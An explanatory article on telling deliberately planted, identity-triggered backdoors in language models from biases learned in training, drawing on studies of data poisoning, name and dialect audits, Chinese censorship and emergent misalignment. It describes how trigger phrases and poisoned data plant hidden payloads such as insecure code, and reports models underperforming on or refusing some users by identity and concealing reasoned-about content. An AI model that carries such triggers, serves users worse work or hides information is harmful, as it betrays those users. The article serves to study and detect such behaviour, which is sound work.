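# Telling planted, identity-triggered behavior in language models from biases learned in training

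## What is the difference between a planted trigger and a learned bias?

Large language models often answer the same question differently when the prompt contains an identity cue, such as a name, dialect, nationality or employer, that hints at who is asking or whom the answer is for. Sometimes the changed answer comes from a planted trigger, a condition on the input that someone deliberately trained the model to respond to with a hidden behavior. The trigger and the hidden behavior together are called a backdoor, and the behavior itself, such as writing a security flaw into generated code, is called the payload. In other cases the changed answer comes from a learned bias, a difference in treatment that the model picked up from its training data without anyone intending it. A planted trigger and a learned bias can produce the same answers to the same prompts.

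Suppose a programmer asks a coding model for a password-reset page for a dental clinic in Lisbon, then repeats the request with only the city changed to Riga. The reset links on the Lisbon page expire after an hour, but those on the Riga page never do, so anyone who finds an old email can take over a patient's account. The programmer sends each request 500 times and finds a serious flaw in 60 of the Lisbon pages and 105 of the Riga pages. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that wide, so the city name changed the code, but the results don't show whether anyone intended it to.

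### How behavior gets into a model

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection between them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes on examples, so nobody writes them by hand. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of patterns but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training then uses sample answers, rewards and penalties to teach the base model to follow instructions and its developer's rules. Activations are the temporary numbers the network computes while it processes a prompt, so they change with every input while the weights stay fixed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can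 download, run and inspect.

Planting a trigger requires only this ordinary training. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example. The experimenters trained a model to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. In a fraction of the training examples, they put "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. A model with a working backdoor accepts the wrong suggestion almost every time the phrase is present. Without the phrase, it still gets about 88 percent of the questions right, as it would without the backdoor, and a tester who did not know the phrase would have to guess it.

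Developers can also plant a trigger during pretraining. The makers of Gaperon-8B planted a short Latin phrase that switches the model's output from English to French, a harmless backdoor that is convenient for research. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines this model. A trigger can also be a person rather than a phrase. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) made speech-recognition models corrupt the transcript when one particular person was speaking.

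### Five possible origins of the difference

The flaws in the Riga pages could have at least five origins, and these differ in who intended what.

The developer may have planted a trigger. In that case, someone decided that Latvian customers should get weaker code, wrote training examples that pair Latvian cues with subtle flaws, and kept quiet about it. A developer controls training, so it is well placed to do this. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes an attacker with the same control, who can use any proportion of poisoned examples and vary them to strengthen the effect. Nationality has a drawback as a trigger because cues such as city names often appear in prompts. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its glossary that a trigger must be rare in normal use to escape suspicion. A single employee may also have planted the trigger, in which case the intent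 would be that employee's and colleagues might not know about it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, count insiders, from junior engineers to chief executives, among the people who could secretly alter a model.

An outsider may have planted the trigger by data poisoning, which means slipping doctored material into a developer's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. An attempt with 100 documents failed. The trigger in these experiments only made the models produce gibberish, so the results do not show that 250 documents would also teach a model to write subtly flawed code for users of one nationality.

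Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario set in 2028 that is closer to the Riga case. Chinese intelligence officers break into an American AI company, study how it filters its training data, and flood public code repositories with material designed to pass the filters. The resulting coding agent adds exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of an American codebase. The outsiders intend the harm, and the developer is one of the victims. Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker who poisons data from outside cannot control whether the material survives filtering or influences the model as intended. Poisoning post-training data gives more control, but most of that data is private, so the attacker usually needs inside access.

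An openly required policy is a third possibility. Article 4 of China's interim measures on generative AI, which CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) cites, requires services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the measures prohibit content that could undermine national unity. A model trained to comply might refuse to write software for a banned organization, as both the lawmakers and the developer intend. Although the developer deliberately trained the model to react to a cue, the refusal is not a backdoor, because the rule is public. A policy can be only partly open, however, as when the law is public but the list of names the developer used in training is not. In the case of the clinic in Riga, an open policy would explain a flat refusal well, but not a working page with a hidden flaw.

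The flaw might still be an unintended side effect of such a policy, because post-training on one subject adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks. If a developer had trained the model to avoid Latvian politics, the model might also have become less careful whenever Latvia came up, including when it wrote code. CrowdStrike, which sells cybersecurity products, suggested a similar explanation for the weaker code that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote after politically sensitive cues, but said it lacked the information to determine the cause.

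Finally, the model may have learned the difference from ordinary text. Perhaps the pretraining data mention Latvian businesses mostly alongside old tutorials and student exercises, and the model continues a prompt about Riga with code of the same quality. Neither the people who wrote the tutorials nor the developer who collected them intended this result. A learned bias can even be specific enough to resemble a planted trigger. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) examines "natural backdoors" in code models, which are inputs that trigger a wrong result although no attacker implanted them. The study traces them in part to pieces of code that appear unusually often with one label in the training data. Consistent with this, the same triggers transfer more readily between models trained on the same dataset.

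These origins can overlap. A developer might discover a learned bias and decide that it is not worth fixing. The developer would then be responsible for leaving it in place, but the bias would still not be a planted trigger.

### Location and intent

People who find a difference like the one between Lisbon and Riga tend to claim both that it is in the weights and that someone put it there on purpose. Each claim needs separate evidence.

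Anyone can check whether a behavior is in an open-weight model's weights by running the downloaded model without the filters and added instructions that surround a commercial service. CrowdStrike did this with DeepSeek-R1. The model still refused some requests, sometimes after drawing up a detailed plan for fulfilling them, and CrowdStrike concluded that the refusals must be "baked into the model weights". In the same report, CrowdStrike also considered it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to produce insecure code. Both conclusions can be true because all five origins can leave a behavior in the weights. A company that wanted to give Latvian customers worse code could also do so without changing the weights, by adding a secret instruction to every prompt that mentions Latvia.

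A planted trigger differs from a learned bias in what people intended, and the model itself may not show that intent. In a contrived example, two companies train a model on the same dataset with the same software and random settings, producing identical weights. The dataset includes thousands of files that pair Latvian names with flawed code. At one company, an engineer chose those files to harm Latvian customers. At the other, an automated crawler collected them along with everything else. Because the two models are identical, neither their answers nor their weights can show which has a backdoor and which has a learned bias.

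Evidence from the model can often show whether a planted trigger or a learned bias is more probable. Someone who plants a trigger usually wants it to work reliably and stay hidden, and training for those goals may produce behavior that training on ordinary text rarely does. However, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can, in some settings, make a backdoored model look exactly like an honest one.

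Security researchers met the same problem in conventional software. Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* defines a backdoor as an "intentional construct", so an analyst who finds suspicious code must also show that the developer understood it to be part of the system. Sometimes the code is enough to show intent, as when a line admits any user who types one particular secret password. But a backdoor can also take the form of an ordinary-looking bug, and Thomas and Francillon conclude that nobody can distinguish such a bug from an accidental one on technical grounds alone. They suggest checking records such as version logs, which show who inserted the code and when, but concede that these don't concretely prove intent either. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) takes a similar view, describing the most blatant sign of a backdoor as an attacker gaining the power to change a project's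 source code, usually through a hijacked account. The problem is harder in neural networks because the weights contain no readable line that checks for the word "Riga", so most suspicious behavior in a model is initially as ambiguous as the ordinary-looking bug.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "backdoor". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) defines a backdoor vulnerability by the existence of a suitable trigger, whether someone injected it or it arose naturally. That definition suits an engineer who has to fix the vulnerability whatever its origin, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to accuse anyone of planting it. A headline about a "backdoor" in a model may use this definition or the narrower one that covers only planted triggers.

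### What a matched control can establish

Before asking whether a behavior was planted or learned, a tester has to know that the identity cue caused the difference in behavior, rather than something else in the prompt. The tester can check this with a matched control, a prompt identical to the test prompt except for the cue under study. The Lisbon request, for example, is a matched control for the Riga request.

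In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,055 programming problems, each in a neutral version and in 18 versions that described the developer by nationality, gender and experience. With the neutral prompt, 67.6 percent of the programs passed every test, compared with an average of 66.0 percent across the 18 descriptions. All 18 scored below neutral, but only the difference for a junior non-binary developer from India remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, 18 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold carry roughly a 60 percent risk of at least one false alarm. Automated security scans found no systematic pattern by persona, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone planted the differences in correctness.

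A neutral control prompt differs from a persona prompt both in the identity described and in whether there is a description at all. Gupta and colleagues found that accuracy rose under all 18 descriptions in a second model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Since every persona lowered the first model's score and raised the second's, much of the effect may well come from having a description, whatever the identity. Comparing prompts that differ only in the identity, such as the same sentence with Lisbon or Riga, removes that doubt.

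Even a perfect matched control, repeated often enough to rule out chance, shows only that the cue changed the output, which any of the five origins could explain. Three other kinds of evidence might help distinguish them. Dose-response is how the size of the effect changes as the cue becomes weaker or stronger, for instance from a Latvian surname to an explicit statement that the customer is in Latvia. Specificity is how narrowly the behavior is limited to one target, one task and one kind of payload. An internal signature is a pattern in the weights or activations that might show where the behavior came from.

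## How differently do models treat people when nobody planned it?

A tester can conclude little from a gap like the one between Lisbon and Riga without knowing how large such gaps are in models that nobody has tampered with. Researchers usually measure these gaps with a method from labor economics. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names such as Emily or Greg drew 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha or Jamal. To audit a language model, researchers repeat one request many times, change only the name, and compare the answers.

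### Names

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer them for a used bicycle. They ran every combination of 42 prompts and 40 names 100 times, for 168,000 answers. When the prompt gave no details about the bicycle, GPT-4 suggested an average offer of $154 to sellers with white-sounding names and $74 to sellers with Black-sounding names. The average was $226 for names suggesting white men and $61 for names suggesting Black women. When the prompt gave the make, model and year, the averages were $342 for white-sounding names and $338 for Black-sounding names. When it also gave a list price of $500, both averages were $394.

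Extra detail sometimes had the opposite effect and created a gap. GPT-4's average offers for a house were about the same for sellers with white-sounding and Black-sounding names until the prompt described the house. Then it offered sellers with white-sounding names roughly $27,000 more on average. In a Chicago city council race, it gave both groups of candidates a 43 percent chance of winning. When the prompt also stated how much money the candidate had raised, its estimates rose to 52 percent for white-sounding names and 45 percent for Black-sounding ones. A tester who tried only one version of each prompt could have reported a large bias or none, depending on the version.

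Salinas and colleagues found similar gaps in models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral, and the gaps followed common American stereotypes, including one that favored Black basketball players. This pattern makes a plan unlikely, because four competing companies had little reason to plant the same preferences, while all of them trained on text written by people who hold those stereotypes. An audit like this can't prove that nobody planned the gaps, but Salinas and colleagues say that it provides no direct evidence of intentional discrimination either.

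OpenAI's audit of its own chatbot, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), found much smaller effects. The researchers replayed real users' requests under different names and found no statistically significant gap in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality. They also used a language model to judge whether pairs of answers reinforced a harmful stereotype. Some pairs will do so by chance. If a model picks at random between suggesting engineering and education projects, a quarter of all pairs will give engineering to John and education to Mary, and another quarter will do the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed a stereotype from the rate of pairs that reinforced one. For gender, the difference was below 0.1 percent of pairs on ordinary English requests, although it exceeded 2 percent when the older GPT-3.5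 Turbo wrote stories.

OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result, but the two audits also tested different kinds of request. Salinas and colleagues asked for a single number about a third person, often with almost nothing to base it on, while most everyday requests contain enough information to make the user's name irrelevant. Even the gaps that Eloundou and colleagues did find could depend on the exact wording of a request. For example, ChatGPT suggested different "ECE" projects for two user names, since "ECE" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request.

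Newer models have replaced most of those tested in 2024, but they still show name effects. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) tested six models that run on a user's own hardware by having them choose between two first names to fill a blank in a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, gender had the largest influence on the choice, followed by the age group associated with the name, its popularity and race. The size of the bias depended heavily on the sentence.

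Not every recent audit finds a gap. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the name on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants mattered about as much as the demographic cues did. The same paper cites Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts to show that different cues for one group can produce biases of different sizes and even opposite directions, so the result of a test using surnames may not hold for one using dialect.

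### Dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 models on tweets in African American English and in Standardized American English. In one version of the test, the paired tweets had the same meaning, with "I be so happy" in one and "I am so happy" in the other. The researchers asked the models what the writer was like, without mentioning race. Three older model families associated the African American English tweets with words such as "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which Americans had also chosen for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. The models matched these writers with less prestigious jobs and sentenced them to death more often in hypothetical murder trials. Tweets with more features of the dialect produced stronger associations. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled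 text showed that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans openly, the models gave only positive descriptions, but they treated people worse when the cue was indirect. The researchers attribute this difference to training on human feedback, which taught the models to avoid openly racist statements without removing the underlying associations. The same pattern might look like concealment to a suspicious tester.

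Later studies show that the test format matters here too. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets one at a time or in pairs, and the bias was larger in pairs. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the method to housing decisions and two Nigerian varieties of English. Native speakers checked the Nigerian sentences, but a language model wrote them, so this part of the test partly reflects how a model imitates Nigerian writing.

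### Education, English and country of origin

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found the largest gap in these audits. The researchers placed a short biography of the user before each of 1,000 multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, answered 95.6 percent correctly with no biography, 94.8 percent for a highly educated Iranian, and 91.7 percent for an American with little schooling. For an Iranian with little schooling, it answered 69.3 percent correctly, compared with the roughly 91 percent expected if the two effects had simply added up.

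Some of the lost answers were refusals. Across the study's questions, Claude refused 10.9 percent when the user was foreign and had little education, and 3.6 percent when given no biography. It refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on topics including nuclear power, weapons and human anatomy, but answered the same questions for other users.

Nothing in the study suggests that Anthropic planned this behavior, but a tester who didn't know the background could easily mistake it for a planted trigger. Two cues that do little separately make scores drop sharply together, and the model withholds facts that it clearly has. The effect also depended on the exact biography. Claude scored about 80 percent with two other biographies of Iranians with little schooling. Meta's small Llama 3 model varied even more, scoring about 90 percent for two highly educated Americans and 67.4 percent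 for a third. GPT-4 stayed above 95 percent in the test where Claude fell to 69.3 percent. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results.

### Code security and harmless wording

The user's identity is one of many things in a prompt that can change the security of generated code. Three recent studies left identity out and varied something else.

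Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, wrote four versions of each of 165 programming tasks, ranging from a precise specification to a vague and partly contradictory request. None mentioned security. They also reworded every prompt twice without changing its meaning. They gave the prompts to ten models and counted security flaws only in programs that did what the task required. Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, started from 150 prompts and deleted one phrase at a time. They gave the resulting prompts to three open-weight models and scanned the code with CodeQL, a tool that searches for known patterns of flaws.

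In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) took real software projects, removed code that had once contained a known vulnerability, and asked models to rewrite it. They changed only which other parts of the project the models could see. Then they attacked the finished programs with a working exploit. This is better evidence than a scan, which gave a different result from the attack on 36.8 percent of the programs that worked.

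| Change to the input | Outcome measured | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms or reordered clauses, same meaning | Flaw rate within one category of weakness | Differences of up to about 5.5 percentage points | Wang and colleagues |
| Vague request instead of a precise one | Flaws in access control | From 13.6% to 49.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| Vague request instead of a precise one | Flaws in calculations | From 4.8% to 4.4% | Wang and colleagues |
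| One phrase deleted | Python programs with a flaw | Up 1.8 to 7.2 points, depending on the model | Cicalese and colleagues |
| One insecure example added | Working code that the attack defeated | Up 6.3 points | Yu and colleagues |
| Irrelevant code of the same length added | Working code that the attack defeated | Up 0.6 points | Yu and colleagues |
| A protective function given a neutral name | Working code that resisted the attack | Down 3.1 points | Yu and colleagues |

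Some of these changes are more harmless than others. A vague request omits real requirements, and deleting a phrase can remove a word a programmer would need, such as "valid". The increases after deletions may also be due to chance, because the comparison uses only 150 original programs per model, giving a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The rewordings by Wang and colleagues and the neutral function name come closest to changes that should not matter. Chance probably accounts for part of the 5.5 points as well.

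Explicit mentions of security don't always have a large effect either. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) added security-related openings to 1,126 requests from real ChatGPT users. The mix of flaw types changed only slightly, with an association of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the Riga example, the flaw rate rose from 12 to 21 percent. That 9-point rise is larger than the effect of any harmless rewording in the table, but only a quarter of the 36-point rise in access-control flaws when requests were vague rather than precise. The 18 developer descriptions that Gupta and colleagues tried on Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the share of correct programs by 1.6 points on average.

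Differences in prompt quality can also create a gap between groups of real users, even when no prompt mentions a name or nationality. Wang and colleagues describe their most precise prompts as typical of an expert engineer and their vaguest as typical of a novice. If one country's customers include more novices, they will probably receive less secure code on average because their requests are vaguer. A matched control removes this effect, but it remains in records of ordinary use.

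### How unplanned differences arise

The simplest mechanism is word association. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. If a name often appears near words about poverty, the name will make such words slightly more probable in later answers, even if no document contains a false claim about people with that name. When a request for a bicycle price includes only a name, the model has little besides these associations to base its answer on. A list price is a much better predictor, which would explain why adding one closed the gap.

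If this mechanism is right, base models should already have the bias. *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game* (2024) supports this prediction. It tested three small models on how much money one named person would entrust to another, and found name-based biases both before and after instruction training. OpenAI's audit gives one example from GPT-4o mini. Before reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards preferred answers, the model responded to "What is 44:4" with a remark about infants for Melissa and one about chromosomes for Anthony. Afterward, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Across four models and several tasks, the biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after this training.

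Post-training can also add biases. Developers ask people to compare answers and then train the model to produce more of what those people prefer. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer an answer that confirms a mistaken belief. If their questions also contain signs of limited education, the model can learn to give such answers to users who show the same signs. Raters may also reward a model for declining to answer someone who seems likely to misunderstand. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggested both explanations for their results but did not test them.

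When models write code, they may treat customers differently mainly because they guess what kind of project the code is for. A short request for a website leaves many security decisions open, such as how long a reset link should work or who may open a patient's file. The model fills these gaps with choices that are common in similar projects. A band's fan site and a defense ministry's control system need different code, and any clue about the customer can shift the model's guess toward one or the other. Wang and colleagues argue that models given vague requests often make unsafe assumptions because the simplest solution is easier to produce than the safest. In a related effect, models in the experiment with insecure examples wrote more exploitable code after seeing exploitable code nearby.

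None of those experiments varied the customer's nationality, so applying the explanation to Riga is an inference. The programmer can test it by telling the model that reset links must expire after an hour. If the model is filling in missing information with a poor guess, this should remove most of the difference, as the list price did for the bicycle.

### Choosing a better null hypothesis

A standard significance test starts with a null hypothesis, here that changing the city makes no difference, and calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. That hypothesis is probably false for most models, so rejecting it reveals little about where the difference came from and may show only that the tester collected enough answers. Suppose the true flaw rates were 12 percent for Lisbon and 13 percent for Riga. With 500 requests per city, a test would usually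 miss the difference. With about 17,000 per city, a test of the same model would find a significant gap four times out of five.

Null results such as Vohra and Ravikiran's suggest that the true difference can be too small to matter for some combinations of model, task and cue, so no single background rate applies everywhere. They don't show that the difference is zero.

A more useful null hypothesis is that Riga differs from Lisbon no more than other cities do. The programmer could send the same request with 40 more cities that an attacker would have no reason to target, and add several rewordings of the Lisbon prompt. If the model treats Riga like the other cities, the chance that Riga has the highest flaw rate of the 41 cities is 1 in 41, or about 2.4 percent. If several other cities also have rates near 21 percent, the result for Riga is unremarkable, however small the probability from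 the original test. If Riga's rate is far above the others, the model responds to Riga unusually strongly. Claude's scores for Iranians with little schooling show that a model can respond this strongly to one group without any sign that anyone planned it.

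## How can political censorship affect tasks that are not political?

A model can also respond unusually to one group because of a public rule. For example, the political censorship that Chinese law requires might, as a side effect, make a model write a worse booking page for a clinic in Tibet. Researchers have measured the censorship in detail but know much less about whether it lowers the quality of other work.

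### What Chinese law requires

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold core socialist values and prohibits, among other things, content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. It also requires measures against discrimination by nationality, ethnicity, faith and region, including during the selection of training data. A Chinese service that deliberately wrote weaker code for Latvians would probably violate Article 4.

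Article 2 limits the measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. However, a developer that serves users in mainland China and abroad may train one model for both, and users abroad then download weights shaped by Chinese rules.

The measures give little detail on how to comply. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, is more specific. Before collecting text from a website or other source, a developer must check a sample and skip the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The developer must also filter all training data, for example with keywords or classifiers. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting separatism to discrimination by nationality.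 The standard also requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors.

To test refusals, developers need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so refusing everything about China is not acceptable. Developers therefore have a reason to train the model on approved answers as well as refusals. Filtering training data leaves gaps in what a model knows, while training on refusals and approved answers teaches it to react to certain subjects. The rules do not require the model to perform worse on neutral tasks.

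### How much censorship researchers have measured

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. The five American models refused at most 2.8 percent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist.

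Training data could explain part of this gap, because decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese web. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. The models refused less often, but the change was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The two groups were also much closer on 30 less sensitive questions. Both results suggest deliberate restrictions, although Pan and Xu caution that comparing existing models cannot prove that the regulations caused these restrictions.

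Counting refusals misses some of the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its final answers when asked to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. The model returned an error or nothing at all for 12 topics (1.9 percent). For another 72 (11.1 percent), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. This never happened with 20 topics unrelated to China, but that sample is small. Even if the true rate were 11 percent, there would be about a one in ten chance of finding no cases among 20 topics.

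Newer models may refuse less often but still censor. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested models that answer questions about images. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals became rarer while answers that promoted the Chinese government's account became more common. Rules that discourage refusals could produce this shift, but the four models also differ in size and design, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause.

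A Chinese-language article on the news site anoni.net, *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), describes an October 2026 test of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Interpretic AI, which publishes a version of this model with the censorship removed, used another language model to judge the answers and counted 98 of 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's list as censored. Interpretic did not name the judging model, and anoni.net had found no independent replication by November 1.

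The clearest result comes from a matched comparison. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in an invented place. The gap of about 62 points between China and the foreign democracy is nearly seven times the gap between Lisbon and Riga, both capitals of democracies. China's public censorship policy is enough to explain the difference, though a tester who knew nothing about it might suspect a planted trigger.

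### Political views in models made elsewhere

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, American models showed a smaller version of the same pattern, refusing 22.9 percent of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. The experiment does not establish why. The models may have refused because of the danger to a user in China, which would have nothing to do with obeying the Chinese government.

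A foreign model can also learn a state's views from its training data. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that commercial models answered more positively about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. The study links the difference to state-controlled media in the training data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Fortune*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among the models that showed this difference. Their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had no apparent reason to favor Beijing in one language, so a learned bias is the most likely explanation.

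Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate censorship from ordinary safety refusals in seven models, mostly made outside China. They replaced politically sensitive prompts with a bland question about whether the model could discuss the topic, and counted any refusal as censorship. That definition is broad, because a model might decline a topic such as terrorism for safety reasons. Most of the models refused at least sometimes.

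A tester therefore cannot tell from a model's country of origin where a political preference came from. A Chinese model could have learned a view from the same state media that influenced GPT-4o, and its developer could also have trained it to express that view.

### Political answers to ordinary questions

Some censorship has already spread beyond the subjects the law covers. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), the Slovak research institute CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about Taiwan and 36 countries. The questions ranged from food to human rights. Anthropic's Claude scored how far each answer drifted from the country in the question to China or its official positions. The table gives the share of answers with substantial drift on the ten most sensitive topics, excluding Taiwan.

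| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

In a test by CEIAS, a question about Australia's view of the international order led Kimi to praise the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Questions about food, geography and history produced normal answers for every country except Taiwan. When asked about Taiwanese cuisine, Qwen began by declaring Taiwan an inalienable part of China. CEIAS asked each question only once per language, through a service that sends requests to various hosts. Some hosts may add their own instructions, so the test does not show how much of the behavior comes from the models' weights.

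Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. Liu and colleagues also included 12 apolitical requests in their experiment. The Chinese models refused those that involved organizing people 8 percentage points more often than those that didn't, while the American models showed no such difference. With so few requests, this is weak evidence that a rule aimed at protest also affects harmless gatherings.

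These examples show that political training can affect neutral requests. But in each one the user can see the refusal or the official wording, and none involves a working program with a hidden flaw. Programming might even make the political behavior less likely. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study by the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) ran Chinese models inside coding-agent software and asked them political questions. The models typically refused and endorsed official positions less often than when they answered as ordinary chatbots.

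### How censorship could weaken code

The simplest explanation is that a request can partly trigger a trained refusal. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests from a banned organization, and a programmer asks it for a members' website for a Tibetan cultural club. The request resembles the forbidden ones, but not closely enough to cause a refusal. The model might then write the site less carefully, leaving out optional steps such as checking who is allowed to read a file.

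Models sometimes partially refuse political requests. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models deflected or heavily qualified 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. None of these experiments tested whether a partial refusal also makes code less secure. If it does, the code should probably have other flaws too, such as missing features or unfinished sections.

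A negative association with the group's name could have the same effect even if the model has no tendency to refuse. If most of the training text about a group describes crime or disorder, its name may lead the model to write code like a careless programmer's. Filtering could strengthen the association by removing favorable text and leaving hostile text. The *Nature* study shows that state media can change what models write about a country, and the dialect experiments by Hofmann and colleagues show that associations with a group can affect decisions about its members. The idea that such associations can also lead to insecure code is only a proposal. If the developer's political filtering created the association, the weaker code would be a side effect of the filtering rather than a learned bias.

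When a request mentions Tibet, a reasoning model may also use part of its reasoning to decide whether it is allowed to answer and how to word the reply, leaving less for checking the program. Qiu and colleagues show that political restrictions can make an answer diverge from the reasoning before it. CEIAS also describes a China Media Project investigation in which Qwen3 produced rules for answering questions about China, such as avoiding negative statements. For questions about Kenya or Belgium, its rules were to answer neutrally. Neither study measured whether reasoning about such rules lowers the quality of code.

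This explanation also cannot apply to a model that answers without a reasoning stage. Yang and colleagues tested nine models without reasoning, switching it off in the two that had it, and still found answers that favored the government's account. Political training can therefore change answers without using up any reasoning, although the same might not be true of its effect on code.

### Emergent misalignment

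Training on one narrow task can also change a model's behavior much more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers to eight such questions were misaligned. Some praised the enslavement of humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

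The researchers used two main controls to find the cause of the change. A model trained on secure code for the same requests remained normal. So did a model trained on the insecure code with the requests rewritten to ask for it openly, for instance for a computer security class. The change therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws, perhaps because the original examples taught the model to act like an assistant that secretly harms its users.

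Betley and colleagues also made a backdoored version. In its training examples, the assistant wrote insecure code when the request began with a short tag and secure code when it didn't. The trained model gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions about half the time with the tag and less than 0.1 percent of the time without it. The tag set off hostile answers about other subjects even though the training had linked it only to insecure code.

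Emergent misalignment might connect censorship to code. If a developer trains a model to mislead users whenever Tibet comes up, the word "Tibet" might come to trigger other bad behavior, including writing insecure code. CrowdStrike offered this as a possible explanation for why DeepSeek-R1 wrote weaker code when prompts included politically sensitive names. The effect could occur even if nobody had trained the model to write flawed code.

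This argument has two important gaps. First, the original experiment trained models on insecure code and found bad behavior elsewhere, whereas the censorship explanation requires training on political answers to produce insecure code. Second, Betley and colleagues used examples of covert harm. A polite refusal to discuss Tibet is much milder, and the security-class control suggests that training is less likely to change a model's character when the assistant doesn't appear to be harming the user. False answers about dissidents may be closer to the original examples, but that would need to be tested.

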